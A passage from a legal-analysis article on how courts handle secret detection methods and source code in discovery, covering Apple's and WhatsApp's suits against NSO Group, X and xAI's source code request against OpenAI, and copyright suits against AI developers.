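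Information disclosed to NSO's side of the lawsuit could reach others in several ways. Apple suggested that hackers might steal it from NSO's lawyers. Just Security argues that people who receive such material become attractive targets simply because they have it, however carefully they obey a protective order. A foreign government might also force a party to hand it over. The Daily Herald reported that employees had left NSO to start or join other spyware companies, sometimes taking its techniques with them.

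A protective order can reduce some of these risks. The judge can bar NSO's employees from seeing the material and require it to stay in the United States, where Israeli authorities can't directly seize it. Theft from a law firm or an expert is harder to prevent, because a thief would ignore the order.

The evidence that secrets spread in this way is mixed. Google found that APT29, a hacking group attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had reused exploits that NSO and another spyware maker, Intellexa, had used earlier. Russia may have bought them from the same suppliers or stolen them from a customer. Either way, spyware techniques do not stay with one company. But documents in a law office aren't exposed in the same way as exploits, which attackers have to send to a target's phone. Other people can capture them there, and researchers often find them this way.

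There is better evidence that people involved in these lawsuits are targets. The victims of the WhatsApp attack included a British lawyer who represented people suing NSO in Israel. Just Security also describes attempts to trick lawyers and researchers into revealing information about cases against the company. Those targets were NSO's opponents, whereas Apple was worried about NSO's lawyers holding its secrets. But a spy who wanted the secrets would have the same reason to target either side.

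NSO had also shown interest in how others detect its products. In the WhatsApp case, it tried for months to obtain testimony and documents about Citizen Lab's research methods, until Hamilton rejected the requests as irrelevant and disproportionate. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty's Security Lab, said that NSO's pursuit of researchers' evidence had a chilling effect on efforts to hold it accountable, "as seen here with Apple" (Abreu, 2024, *Apple Files to Drop Lawsuit against NSO Following Revelations by Forbidden Stories*).

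Lubin goes further and presents Apple's withdrawal as a success for NSO's strategy of turning discovery against its accusers. The public record gives this only limited support. NSO told the court that it had "prepared" discovery requests to Apple, but did not say it had sent any. Apple seems to have withdrawn because of what it expected NSO to ask for.

### How much Apple would have had to reveal

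In its motion, Apple does not explain why a suit about FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 exploit, would require it to disclose the detection methods it was using in 2024. Citizen Lab had already published a technical analysis of the exploit, and Apple relied on that analysis in its complaint.

Apple could also have cited Hamilton's ruling of August 27. NSO had called WhatsApp's investigation of the attack a core issue, but Hamilton ruled that the core issue was whether NSO had monitored WhatsApp's users, and that WhatsApp did not have to prove anything about the investigation itself. Donato didn't have to follow Hamilton, but Apple could have made the same argument to him.

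Apple's fear of disclosure was more realistic for the injunction it wanted than for damages over the original attack. A plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction generally has to show that it faces continuing or future harm. In 2021 Apple said it had seen no successful remote attacks on devices running iOS 15, then its latest iPhone software. To prove that NSO was still a threat three years later, Apple would probably have needed newer evidence, and NSO could reasonably have asked how Apple had detected the attacks and linked them to NSO.

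### Whether the suit was still worth winning

NSO Group rejected the point about other spyware companies in its reply, *Defendants' Statement in Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice* (2024). It said that new companies can always enter a market and that any lawsuit affects only the parties to it. It also noted that Apple had not named any new competitors.

NSO was right that in 2021, too, an injunction would have bound only NSO. But Apple's point was that NSO now accounted for less of the danger. Ronald Deibert, the director of Citizen Lab and a leading critic of NSO, agreed, telling reporters that NSO was "on the ropes" and "no longer the only firm in town".

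However, the outcome of the WhatsApp case suggests that Apple underestimated what it could win. NSO said that WhatsApp's injunction could put it out of business, so a court order still seriously threatened the weakened company. Berger (2026) also argues in *Litigating Commercial Spyware* that large technology companies have reasons to sue beyond the one defendant. They expect to face other spyware makers later and benefit from a precedent that applies to all of them, so on this view the growth of the industry made a victory more useful.

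Apple had stronger grounds for worrying that it would not get NSO's evidence. According to court filings quoted by Rueckert and Pfenniger, WhatsApp had received no documents about the relevant spyware by July 17, 2024, almost five months after Hamilton ordered NSO to produce information about it. WhatsApp still won, partly by questioning NSO's executives under oath, but Apple could not have known in September 2024 that this would happen. Just Security reports that the executives' testimony showed that Pegasus was a package of products and services, including equipment at the customer's premises. The customer typed in a phone number, and NSO's system installed the spyware and extracted the data.

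Berger thinks the main difference between the companies was that WhatsApp was willing to continue its lawsuit despite the obstacles. He suggests that technical considerations, the strategy in each case or a different attitude to litigation might explain the difference.

Apple's doubts about the value of the suit make its withdrawal harder to interpret. If Apple expected to gain little, even a modest risk to its detection methods would have been enough reason to withdraw. It may also have had commercial reasons to avoid discovery. NSO's defenses included blaming Apple for selling vulnerable software, and NSO might have asked for records of security flaws that Apple would rather not discuss. Apple told the court its only purpose was to protect its users. That may well be true, but the withdrawal doesn't show how large Apple thought the risk was.

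### NSO's reply and the evidence about leaks

NSO agreed that the case should end but wanted a dismissal with prejudice, which would have stopped Apple from bringing the same claims again. Failing that, it wanted Apple to pay for any legal work that NSO could not reuse in a later suit.

NSO Group responded to the concern about the danger of disclosure by saying that exchanging information is part of suing somebody in the United States. It asked how Apple, or any other party, could follow the rules without disclosing relevant information. This was a fair criticism, because Apple had chosen to sue and admitted that it knew disclosure would follow, but it did not establish whether this particular disclosure would be safe. The rules also allow a judge to restrict or forbid discovery, so the general duty to disclose does not mean that a party must always hand over relevant information.

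NSO's better argument was that nobody had shown that a litigant's confidential material had leaked. By May 2024 NSO had received thousands of documents from WhatsApp and Meta, according to The Intercept (2024), and NSO said that neither it nor its lawyers had disclosed confidential material to anyone who wasn't entitled to see it. This is some evidence that the material stayed confidential, but it is NSO's own account, and NSO might not have noticed a theft.

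Apple's only specific example of a leak was the hack of Israel's justice ministry. Apple described the stolen files as "allegedly highly controlled materials connected to the parallel WhatsApp litigation", which made them sound more relevant than they were. Rueckert and Pfenniger do not report finding in them any of the evidence WhatsApp had produced under the US protective order. The files included a draft of an NSO court filing, with edits that appeared to come from an Israeli official, and an invoice from an American law firm advising the ministry.

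The hack is therefore very little evidence of whether US protective orders work. It does show that hackers will attack an organization that holds documents about a spyware lawsuit, and that NSO's drafts had reached a government office whose security was poor enough to be breached. A judge could respond by keeping Apple's material from NSO's offices and the Israeli government.

Apple could have used a better example from its own patent fight with Samsung. In March 2012, Samsung's law firm posted an expert report online for its client without properly blacking out the confidential terms of Apple's license agreements. The firm emailed instructions for opening the report to more than 90 Samsung employees. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015), more than 200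 unauthorized people eventually received the terms.

One of the firm's junior lawyers noticed the mistake in December 2012, but Apple's lawyers didn't learn of it until the following August. By then, a Samsung executive negotiating with Nokia had recited the terms of Nokia's license with Apple and said that "all information leaks". He later said that he had been joking about breaking the protective order and that the figure he gave was an estimate from public information. A magistrate judge ordered Samsung and its lawyers to pay Apple and Nokia just over $2 million in fees and costs.

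This breach happened under a protective order in the same federal district, and the material belonged to Apple. The money could compensate Apple for its legal costs, but it could not undo the disclosure, because 200 people had already read the material. The breach also shows a weakness in guarded inspection. Experts who can view detection methods only on a controlled computer still have to write reports about what they find, and a report is much easier to send to the wrong person.

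More evidence supporting Apple's position emerged after the case ended. Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) described a breach of the federal courts' own records system. The hackers used stolen passwords and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed documents. Unnamed sources said investigators had found evidence that a Russian state-sponsored group was involved. In fall 2024, around the time Donato was deciding Apple's motion, the judiciary hired a security company to deal with the breach. In September 2025, more than 20 federal courts stopped people from viewing sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025).

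Most discovery material passes between the parties' lawyers and never enters the court's files, so this breach would not necessarily have exposed Apple's methods. They would have been at risk once a party attached documents describing them to a motion. Some courts now require lawyers to file sealed records on paper, and Apple could have requested the same.

These incidents justify concern about leaks, but not Apple's claim that every form of disclosure was too dangerous. Neither Apple's motion nor NSO's reply mentions any attempt to arrange a secure inspection or a review of the detection methods by a neutral expert. Apple supported its motion with a declaration from one of its outside lawyers, not from a security engineer who could have explained what a leak would reveal. A judge would require much stronger support from a defendant who wanted to avoid discovery altogether.

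### The dismissal order

Donato granted the dismissal on November 12, 2024, in the two-page *Order re Voluntary Dismissal and Sealing* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He described Apple's "primary worry" as the risk that discovery would reveal the measures it had taken to protect users, but he did not rule on whether that worry was well founded.

He didn't have to, because the legal test concerned the effect on NSO. A court in the Ninth Circuit should normally let a plaintiff withdraw unless the defendant would suffer "plain legal prejudice", such as the loss of a legal claim or argument. The possibility of a second lawsuit isn't enough. Donato found that NSO hadn't identified any legal interest that dismissal would harm. He also rejected NSO's suggestion that Apple's complaint about obstacles to getting evidence proved that the case belonged in Israel.

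Both sides had told Donato that courts choosing between dismissal with and without prejudice also consider whether the plaintiff has adequately explained its need to withdraw. He could have examined Apple's fears about disclosure under that factor, but his order does not discuss the factor. He relied instead on the lack of prejudice to NSO and on how little had happened in the case.

Donato also refused to make Apple pay NSO's legal fees. NSO had not documented any particular costs, and he thought they were probably modest because NSO had already made the same argument about moving the case to Israel in the WhatsApp litigation.

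Apple is free to sue NSO again, but its options are limited. The federal hacking statute gives a plaintiff two years from the act, or from discovering the damage, to file a claim, so Apple would probably be too late to bring that claim again over the 2021 attack. A suit over a more recent attack would raise the same problem of explaining how Apple had detected it.

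## WhatsApp's 2026 contempt motion: secrecy at the cost of proof

On June 8, 2026, WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in civil contempt, which would penalize it until it obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp said it had caught NSO using the service again, but it would not fully explain how it knew the activity was NSO's. Hamilton denied the motion on October 16.

### The accusation and the evidence

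The injunction became enforceable on January 28, 2026, and WhatsApp claimed that NSO began violating it almost immediately. According to The Wire (2026), WhatsApp alleged in its motion that NSO had created at least 23 WhatsApp accounts and 34 groups between January and early June, and had used more than 20 of the groups to test or demonstrate spyware. WhatsApp also alleged that in February and April an NSO customer had used NSO's infrastructure to send WhatsApp users links that would try to install malware on their phones if clicked.

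*WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the parts of the injunction that WhatsApp relied on. They apply even if NSO acts through a proxy and require it to cut off its customers' access to technology that depends on WhatsApp. WhatsApp therefore argued that NSO was responsible for the links even if a customer had sent them. It wanted daily fines that would rise until NSO complied, a list of every account and IP address NSO was using on WhatsApp, and sworn certifications from NSO's chief executive and executive chairman.

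All of WhatsApp's evidence came from a written declaration by Andrew Blaich, a security engineer on Meta's threat intelligence team. He said the groups appeared across at least 13 countries and had names such as "Tests in Mali 10.03.2026". He also said that a user had reported a photograph, sent from one of the accounts, of a desk mat with the NSO logo, and that the malicious links led to web domains that Meta connected to a larger cluster it had previously associated with NSO.

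Blaich was vaguer about what tied the 23 accounts to NSO. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), he wrote that they carried "technical and behavioral signatures" that Meta had previously associated with NSO's testing. The signatures included registration patterns, device information and connections to "known NSO-controlled infrastructure", but he did not disclose the actual markers. WhatsApp told Hamilton that revealing its methods could make it much harder to fight spyware companies.

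Most of this evidence depends on Meta's earlier conclusions. The group name "Tests in Mali" suggests that somebody was running tests there, but it points to NSO only if NSO had used similar names before, and nobody outside Meta could check how Meta had established that. Somebody else might also have been using NSO's techniques, since former employees had taken some of them to other spyware companies. The desk mat was more direct evidence, but it came from a single account.

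NSO used this gap to argue that WhatsApp had not adequately linked the conduct to NSO. WhatsApp replied that NSO hid its activity behind anonymizing infrastructure and used the resulting uncertainty "as a defense", according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026). That may explain why better evidence was hard to find, but it doesn't replace that evidence. In 2024 Hamilton had held missing evidence against NSO because NSO had disobeyed her order to produce it. Hiding from Meta's investigators is not the same as disobeying a court order, and innocent companies also use anonymizing services.

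### The standard and the ruling

In most civil disputes, a party must show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not, but a party alleging civil contempt needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the other side violated a specific court order. The Supreme Court explained in *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), a dispute over river water, that this standard requires the judge or jury to find a claim "highly probable". The standard is lower than the criminal one, proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

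Hamilton heard argument on August 20 and ruled in an 11-page order that Blaich's declaration did not meet the standard. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk in choosing to limit the level of detail" in its evidence. She found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation. As Rijo points out, she did not find that NSO had complied with the injunction.

The ruling is consistent with Hamilton's August 2024 decision that WhatsApp could withhold details of its security defenses at its own risk. Withholding them did not hurt WhatsApp's case at the time, because NSO's executives and documents established what had happened in 2019. In 2026 WhatsApp had no such testimony about the new accounts, and its detection methods were the main proof that the accounts belonged to NSO.

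### Access Now's objection

The digital rights group Access Now criticized the decision. Its senior tech-counsel, Natalia Krapiva, told Smalley that exposing WhatsApp's methods could help other attackers as well as NSO, a danger Apple had also cited. Requiring WhatsApp to disclose them to hold NSO accountable would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry", she said.

Krapiva is right that an injunction against a spyware company is worth little if the victim can't safely prove a violation. Each attempt at enforcement could show the company how to avoid detection and so make the next one harder. But "complete impunity" goes too far, because WhatsApp had already won damages and an injunction without disclosing its detection methods.

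The main answer to her is that a defendant must be able to contest the evidence against it. Suppose NSO had nothing to do with one of the 23 accounts. If Meta identified the server the account had connected to, NSO might be able to show that it belonged to somebody else. If Meta says only that the server was "known" to be NSO's, NSO can only deny it. Hamilton would then have had to impose daily fines on the word of the company asking for them. NSO's history makes the accusation more believable, but a rule that let WhatsApp win this way would also apply to defendants with no such history.

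The objection is also strongest against public disclosure, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Hamilton demanded it. A court has several ways to let some people examine evidence while keeping it from others.

### Between full disclosure and none

The mildest option is a sealed filing, in which the party puts a redacted version on the public docket and gives the full version to the judge and, normally, to the other side. Courts in the Ninth Circuit generally require "compelling reasons" to seal material closely connected to the merits of a case, because the public has an interest in knowing why a court ruled as it did. Sealing would have kept Meta's markers from other spyware makers, unless someone broke into the court's files. It is usually fair to the opponent, who sees the full filing, but NSO would therefore have seen the markers.

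A protective order can go further and restrict the material to the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that kept a software company's in-house lawyer from seeing competitors' trade secrets, because he advised his employer on business matters and could hardly have forgotten what he had read. An independent consultant could examine the material instead. In NSO's case, an outside expert could have tested Meta's reasoning. But only NSO's staff would know whether a particular device or server was theirs, and the lawyers could not have shown them the evidence. A judge could reduce this problem by letting the lawyers ask a named employee about specific facts, such as one server address.

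In camera review keeps the material from the opponent's lawyers as well. Judges often use it to decide whether a document is privileged or must be handed over, but using it to decide who wins is much harder to justify. In *Lynn v. Regents of the University of California* (1981), a sex discrimination case, the trial judge had considered a professor's tenure file that her lawyers had never seen. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. If Hamilton had found NSO in contempt based on markers that NSO's lawyers had never seen, NSO would have had a strong argument on appeal. She would also have had to evaluate technical evidence without anyone pointing out its flaws.

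Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint a neutral expert to do that evaluation and report the findings to both sides. The expert could have examined Meta's records and reported how often the same signatures had appeared on accounts unconnected to NSO. Hamilton would have learned much more from this than from Blaich's statement that Meta had "high confidence" in its attribution of the links. However, the rule also allows either party to question the expert under oath, and NSO would naturally have asked what the signatures were. The judge can limit those questions, but the more she limits them, the less NSO can test the expert's findings.

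The last option is to give the other side a summary instead of the original. Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 allows summaries of material too large to examine conveniently in court, but the other side must have access to the originals, so the rule doesn't help a party that wants to keep them secret. A closer example is *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), in which the government had frozen a charity's assets, relying partly on classified information. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the government could use the information, but held that it should have taken steps to reduce the unfairness, such as giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. A private company would find it harder to get the same treatment as a government agency protecting national security. A summary also has to be specific enough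 for the other side to answer, and Blaich's declaration, which was in effect a summary of Meta's evidence, did not have enough detail.

### What WhatsApp could have tried

The public record does not show that WhatsApp offered any of these arrangements for the withheld markers. Neither Rijo nor Smalley mentions an offer, but the supplemental briefs may have discussed one, and WhatsApp may have filed some of its evidence under seal. Hamilton's phrase "choosing to limit" suggests that she thought WhatsApp could have provided more. It is unclear whether she considered how WhatsApp could have done so securely, so the ruling is weak evidence that secure methods fail.

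WhatsApp could probably have disclosed less than its whole method. It needed to prove only one violation to establish contempt, so it could have chosen the few accounts whose markers were least valuable and explained those in detail to NSO's outside lawyers and an expert. It had already published three of the domains so that people could check whether they had been targeted (Muncaster, *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts*, 2026). It had also taken down the test accounts and groups (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). If NSO was behind them, it already knew that WhatsApp had caught them, though perhaps not how.

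WhatsApp could instead have sought the proof from NSO. The Ninth Circuit said in *California Department of Social Services v. Leavitt* (2008) that a court should allow discovery after judgment when there are significant questions about whether a party is obeying an injunction. That standard is much lower than clear and convincing evidence, and the group names and the desk mat might have met it. WhatsApp wanted NSO to list its accounts and IP addresses as part of the penalty for contempt. If it had first obtained an order for the same list as discovery, NSO would have had to answer or risk another sanction for withholding evidence. Judging by NSO's record, this would probably have been slow, but it would have put less pressure on Meta to reveal its methods.

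### An AI developer that has to prove misuse

An AI developer would face a similar choice if it sued a customer for using its model to write malware. It might have caught the customer with misuse filters and monitoring rules that it doesn't want other attackers to study. The customer could reply, as NSO did, that the developer had blamed the wrong person.

The developer would often have better evidence than WhatsApp, though. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it can't read them in transit, and it learned about the malicious links from users' reports. A developer that keeps conversation logs can show what the customer asked for and what the model answered. Because the customer wrote the requests, showing them to the customer reveals little about the filters.

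Even logs can reveal gaps in a developer's filters. If the developer produces only the conversations that the filters flagged, a customer who remembers their other conversations can work out which harmful requests got through. Producing every conversation from the relevant accounts would avoid this.

Proving who was behind an account is harder. A banned customer may return under several false names, and the developer may connect the accounts through payment details, devices or the way the customer writes requests. These resemble Blaich's signatures and raise the same question of how often a match is wrong. A neutral expert could test the matching method on accounts whose owners are already known and report the error rate, without telling the customer which details the developer compares. The customer would still need enough information about the accounts attributed to it to dispute the match.

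The standard of proof would also be lower in an ordinary lawsuit for breach of the terms of use. The developer would only have to show that misuse by this customer was more likely than not, so a declaration like Blaich's might carry more weight than it did in the contempt proceeding. But the customer could also demand discovery about the detection system and question the developer's investigator before trial. The developer would have the best chance of keeping its monitoring rules secret if it used them only to find suspicious accounts, then proved its case with logs, payment records and other evidence it was willing to disclose.

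## X Corp. v. Apple and OpenAI: source code refused to a competitor

In January 2026, Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI asked for OpenAI's source code in a lawsuit about a business deal rather than the code's behavior. xAI's chatbot, Grok, competes directly with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request on January 22.

### Why X and xAI wanted the code

In June 2024, Apple and OpenAI announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into iOS, the iPhone's operating system. X and xAI sued both companies in August 2025 under federal antitrust law. They alleged that the deal was exclusive, shut out Grok and other chatbots, and protected Apple's monopoly in smartphones and OpenAI's in chatbots. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), they put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market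 at 80 percent. Apple and OpenAI replied that the arrangement had never been exclusive, as Constantin (2026) reports in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*.

The request for code came from a possible defense. If Apple could not have built Grok into the iPhone anyway, its deal with OpenAI did not keep xAI out. Apple hinted at this when it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that antitrust law did not require it to work with every chatbot regardless of safety, quality or "technical feasibility", according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). District Judge Mark Pittman let the suit go ahead in November 2025 without explaining why (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition*, 2025).

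OpenAI then argued that technical reasons prevented Apple from integrating Grok, according to 9to5Mac's *Judge denies Musk’s bid to force OpenAI to hand over source code*. X and xAI said they needed OpenAI's code to answer any such defense. They also wanted to use it to show that Apple could have offered several companies' chatbots on the iPhone at once.

### What OpenAI offered instead

OpenAI said that its code was irrelevant and that X and xAI could get what they needed in other ways. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), which Ray signed, lists the alternatives. OpenAI had already produced technical documents on the function, design and implementation of the relevant application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another's and get answers back. These documents were a reasonable substitute because engineers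 who connect a phone to an outside chatbot normally work from a description of its API, without seeing the code behind it.

OpenAI also offered a choice of two stipulations, which are agreements between the parties about facts or evidence that generally bind them for the rest of the case. The parties could agree that neither side would rely on proprietary source code as evidence, or they could rule out any argument that integration was technically infeasible for reasons related to source code.

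A stipulation can remove the need for disclosure because the parties only have to prove facts that are in dispute. If OpenAI can't argue that something in its code kept Grok off the iPhone, X doesn't need the code to show otherwise. One proportionality factor is how much disclosure would help resolve the case, and here it would then help little, while the risk of a leak would be the same. The drone maker Parrot had made a similar offer about its on-board code.

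A stipulation's value depends on its wording. If the parties had agreed only not to use source code as evidence, OpenAI's engineers might still have drawn on their knowledge of a system that X's experts could not examine to testify that Grok would not have worked. It would have helped X more if OpenAI had given up the infeasibility argument, but OpenAI could still have blamed Apple's software or Grok itself. Apple had also raised feasibility, but it is unclear whether it would have joined the agreement.

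X and xAI rejected both offers. In Ray's view, they were telling a competitor to hand over "its most sensitive proprietary information" or admit that Apple could have integrated Grok. That admission would have helped them more than either stipulation. Antitrust plaintiffs have to show that the violation caused their loss, so even if OpenAI never raised the subject, X might have had to prove that Apple could have used Grok. But OpenAI's code was an odd source for that proof, since xAI's engineers know how Grok works and Apple's know what it takes to connect a chatbot to iOS.

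### Ray's reasons

Ray held that the code was irrelevant. X and xAI claimed that Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok and conspired to create a monopoly, and he did not see "at this stage" how OpenAI's code related to those claims. He added that even if the code were relevant, producing it would be disproportionate.

Ray explained that he would not order anyone to produce such sensitive material unless the party requesting it showed that it had first "attempted to gather" what it needed from other sources. X and xAI had not shown this. They still had plenty of opportunities, he wrote, to collect evidence on feasibility without "unfettered access" to the code.

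His ruling on relevance is the less convincing of the two. Relevance is a low bar, and Ray quoted an earlier decision under which a document can be relevant even if it proves or disproves nothing on its own. He also expected X to keep collecting evidence about feasibility, which makes sense only if feasibility mattered to the case. If it did, code that might help settle the question was at least slightly relevant. The stronger objection was that X had not shown why it needed the code when it had other sources, which is a question of proportionality.

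Ray cited no authority for his condition, but it resembles the existing rule on less burdensome sources and the showing of need that *Remington Arms* requires for trade secrets. He in effect required a party to try documents and witnesses first and ask for code only if they leave a gap. This sequence seems sensible, since WhatsApp won its main claim without the Pegasus code.

X and xAI asked for the code early, filing their motion on January 5, a little over four months after they sued. Depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, were not due to start until April, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. X and xAI could have returned to Ray later if a witness had blamed the code or if the API documents had turned out to be incomplete. Ray did not say how hard a party must try the alternatives first, though his word "attempted" suggests that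 it doesn't have to exhaust them.

X's conduct may also have counted against it. Ray complained that the case already had more than 135 docket entries and was "replete with countless discovery disputes". 9to5Mac reports that X and xAI had also sent document requests to at least eight foreign companies, and that South Korea had rejected one as too broad a week earlier. Ray might have been more receptive to a plaintiff that had made a few narrow requests, but it would still have had to explain why it needed the code.

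Ray's ruling let OpenAI keep its code without formally giving up the infeasibility argument, because he mentioned OpenAI's offers but did not make his refusal depend on them. Rule 37(c)(1) gives X some protection, since it generally stops a party from using evidence at trial that it should have disclosed earlier, but it might not stop an engineer from describing the system from memory. Ray could have closed this gap by refusing disclosure on the condition that OpenAI give up any argument X would need the code to answer.

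### A rival's secrets and danger to the public

Ray called the code "highly sensitive", but he seems to have meant that it was commercially valuable. He described it as proprietary and confidential, and said it "would be of great interest to Plaintiffs". He did not find that a leak would endanger anyone outside the lawsuit, and he mentioned no argument from OpenAI that it would. He also did not define "source code", which 9to5Mac calls a loose label. His ruling therefore does not show whether X also wanted the model's weights, or whether he would have treated them differently.

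OpenAI had good reason to worry about xAI in particular. xAI was suing it in California over the alleged theft of xAI's source code, and Musk was suing it there for abandoning its founding mission. Law360 reports that in December 2025 the parties to the Texas case agreed to bring to the Texas judge any dispute about using its discovery in a California suit against OpenAI. Employees also moved between the companies. In a February 2026 brief accusing xAI of destroying messages, OpenAI (2026) relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who by then worked for OpenAI. Anyone who studied a rival's code and then changed jobs in the same way could hardly forget what they had read.

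But competitors do sometimes get each other's secrets in discovery, as Yangtze Memory did from Micron, provided that only outside lawyers and experts can see them. The parties in Texas used a similar restriction, and according to OpenAI, X and xAI had marked some of their own answers "outside counsel's eyes only". Ray did not discuss whether outside experts could have inspected the code on a controlled computer, and he didn't need to once he had found that X had no need for the code. His ruling is therefore little help in deciding whether guarded inspection is safe enough when the other side is a competitor.

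### When the code itself is in dispute

The result could easily have been different if X and xAI had sued over what OpenAI's code did. WhatsApp alleged that Pegasus was used to cause the harm, so Hamilton readily saw why the spyware's code mattered.

Trade secret cases can also depend on source code. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* gives the example of *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving car company's former chief executive allegedly copied its source code and founded a competitor. The most direct way to test such an accusation is to compare the two companies' code. API documents would be a poor substitute, because two programs can do the same job without sharing a line of code. A promise by the defendant not to rely on its own code would not help either, because the plaintiff is the one who needs that code. The defendant could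 make the comparison unnecessary only by admitting the copying, which would concede much of the case.

xAI's trade secret suit in California was closer to this kind of case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without permission to amend. She ruled that asking new employees about their past work was not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If that suit had survived, xAI would have had a much better reason to ask for OpenAI's code than it ever had in Texas.

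### After the ruling

X and xAI had 14 days to ask Pittman to overturn Ray's source code ruling. Law360's chronology of the case, which runs to mid-May, lists no such objection, and as far as the public record shows, Pittman never reviewed the ruling. X and xAI did object to a later order from Ray that gave OpenAI access to relevant messages in Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts. Pittman rejected that objection the day after they filed it, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*.

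In January, Ray had also left undecided a request by X and xAI that OpenAI search the records of Jan Leike. Leike, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI in May 2024, shortly before it announced the Apple deal. Apfelpatient, a German site that covers Apple, reports that the court blocked this request too.

X and xAI got other evidence about the integration. A second *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, dated May 13, required Apple to search the files of Craig Federighi, its head of software, because Ray thought Federighi had probably been a key decision-maker. Ray also extended the period for which Apple had to produce its weekly reports on the integration. These sources were likely to be more useful than OpenAI's code for showing whether Apple could have added Grok. X and xAI had filed another motion against OpenAI in April, but the two sides settled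 its substantive requests before the hearing, and Ray's May ruling does not mention source code. The deadline for discovery was July 31, so a new request for the code would now come very late.

In September, X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the rest of the case. The judge first ordered the companies to give him a copy for private (in camera) review (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that the settlement was irrelevant and that OpenAI could not see it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Private review works well for a contract, which a judge can read without help, but a judge would probably need a neutral expert to review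 a large body of source code.

A jury in Fort Worth will hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), which cites Reuters. If OpenAI argues at trial that Apple could not have integrated Grok, Pittman may have to decide how much its engineers can say about code that X's experts have never seen.

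## Copyright suits against AI developers: inspection under guard

Copyright plaintiffs have seen much more of OpenAI's systems than X and xAI did. Since 2023, authors, artists and news publishers have sued AI developers for copying their work to train models. Judges in these suits have ordered developers to give plaintiffs access to training data and millions of user conversations, and have let their experts read source code. These plaintiffs can show need more easily than X could, because they accuse the developers of copying and any copies would be in the training data.

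### Training data and source code

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action in California, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on their books. OpenAI had already produced two datasets that the authors said contained pirated copies. They also wanted all of a third dataset, English Colang. OpenAI offered only its documents of 20,000 words or more, which the authors said would miss some of the infringement. OpenAI replied that producing everything would be burdensome and would expose the dataset on a less secure system.

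On January 27, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the court also took OpenAI's security concern seriously. It sealed the dataset's size and technical specifications and told the parties to file an updated security protocol, also under seal. Sealing the protocol makes sense because its details could help a thief, but other judges can't learn from it what level of security the court thought was enough.

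In 2024, the court hearing The New York Times' suit against OpenAI set stricter terms for ChatGPT's source code, allowing inspection only in a secure room with no internet connection. Unlike X, the Times was suing over how OpenAI built and ran ChatGPT.

Plaintiffs have also lost some of these disputes, often because of how they worded their requests. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors suing Meta over its Llama models asked the court for additional Llama source code. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused because they could not point to any earlier discovery request that covered code, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2024). Meta said it had already produced the book datasets it used for training. The authors also asked about every other copy of those books inside the company, but Hixson refused that too because their requests had covered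 only training.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists asked the image-generation company Midjourney for all its training datasets, which they called "among the most crucial evidence in this case". Midjourney wanted to produce only the data it had taken from LAION, a public collection of image links and captions, and argued that the rest was irrelevant and too burdensome to produce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Midjourney in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). A copyright plaintiff therefore still has to connect each dataset to its claims.

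### A guarded inspection from start to finish

The Northern District of California publishes a model protective order for patent cases and others involving highly sensitive secrets. Its judges presume the terms are reasonable, and parties usually negotiate changes to suit their case.

Before an expert sees any code, the side that hired the expert discloses the person's employer and recent clients. Under the model order, the expert can't be a past or current employee of a party or its competitor, and must sign a promise to obey the order. If the owner of the code objects, the judge applies the same test that Hamilton used for WhatsApp's experts.

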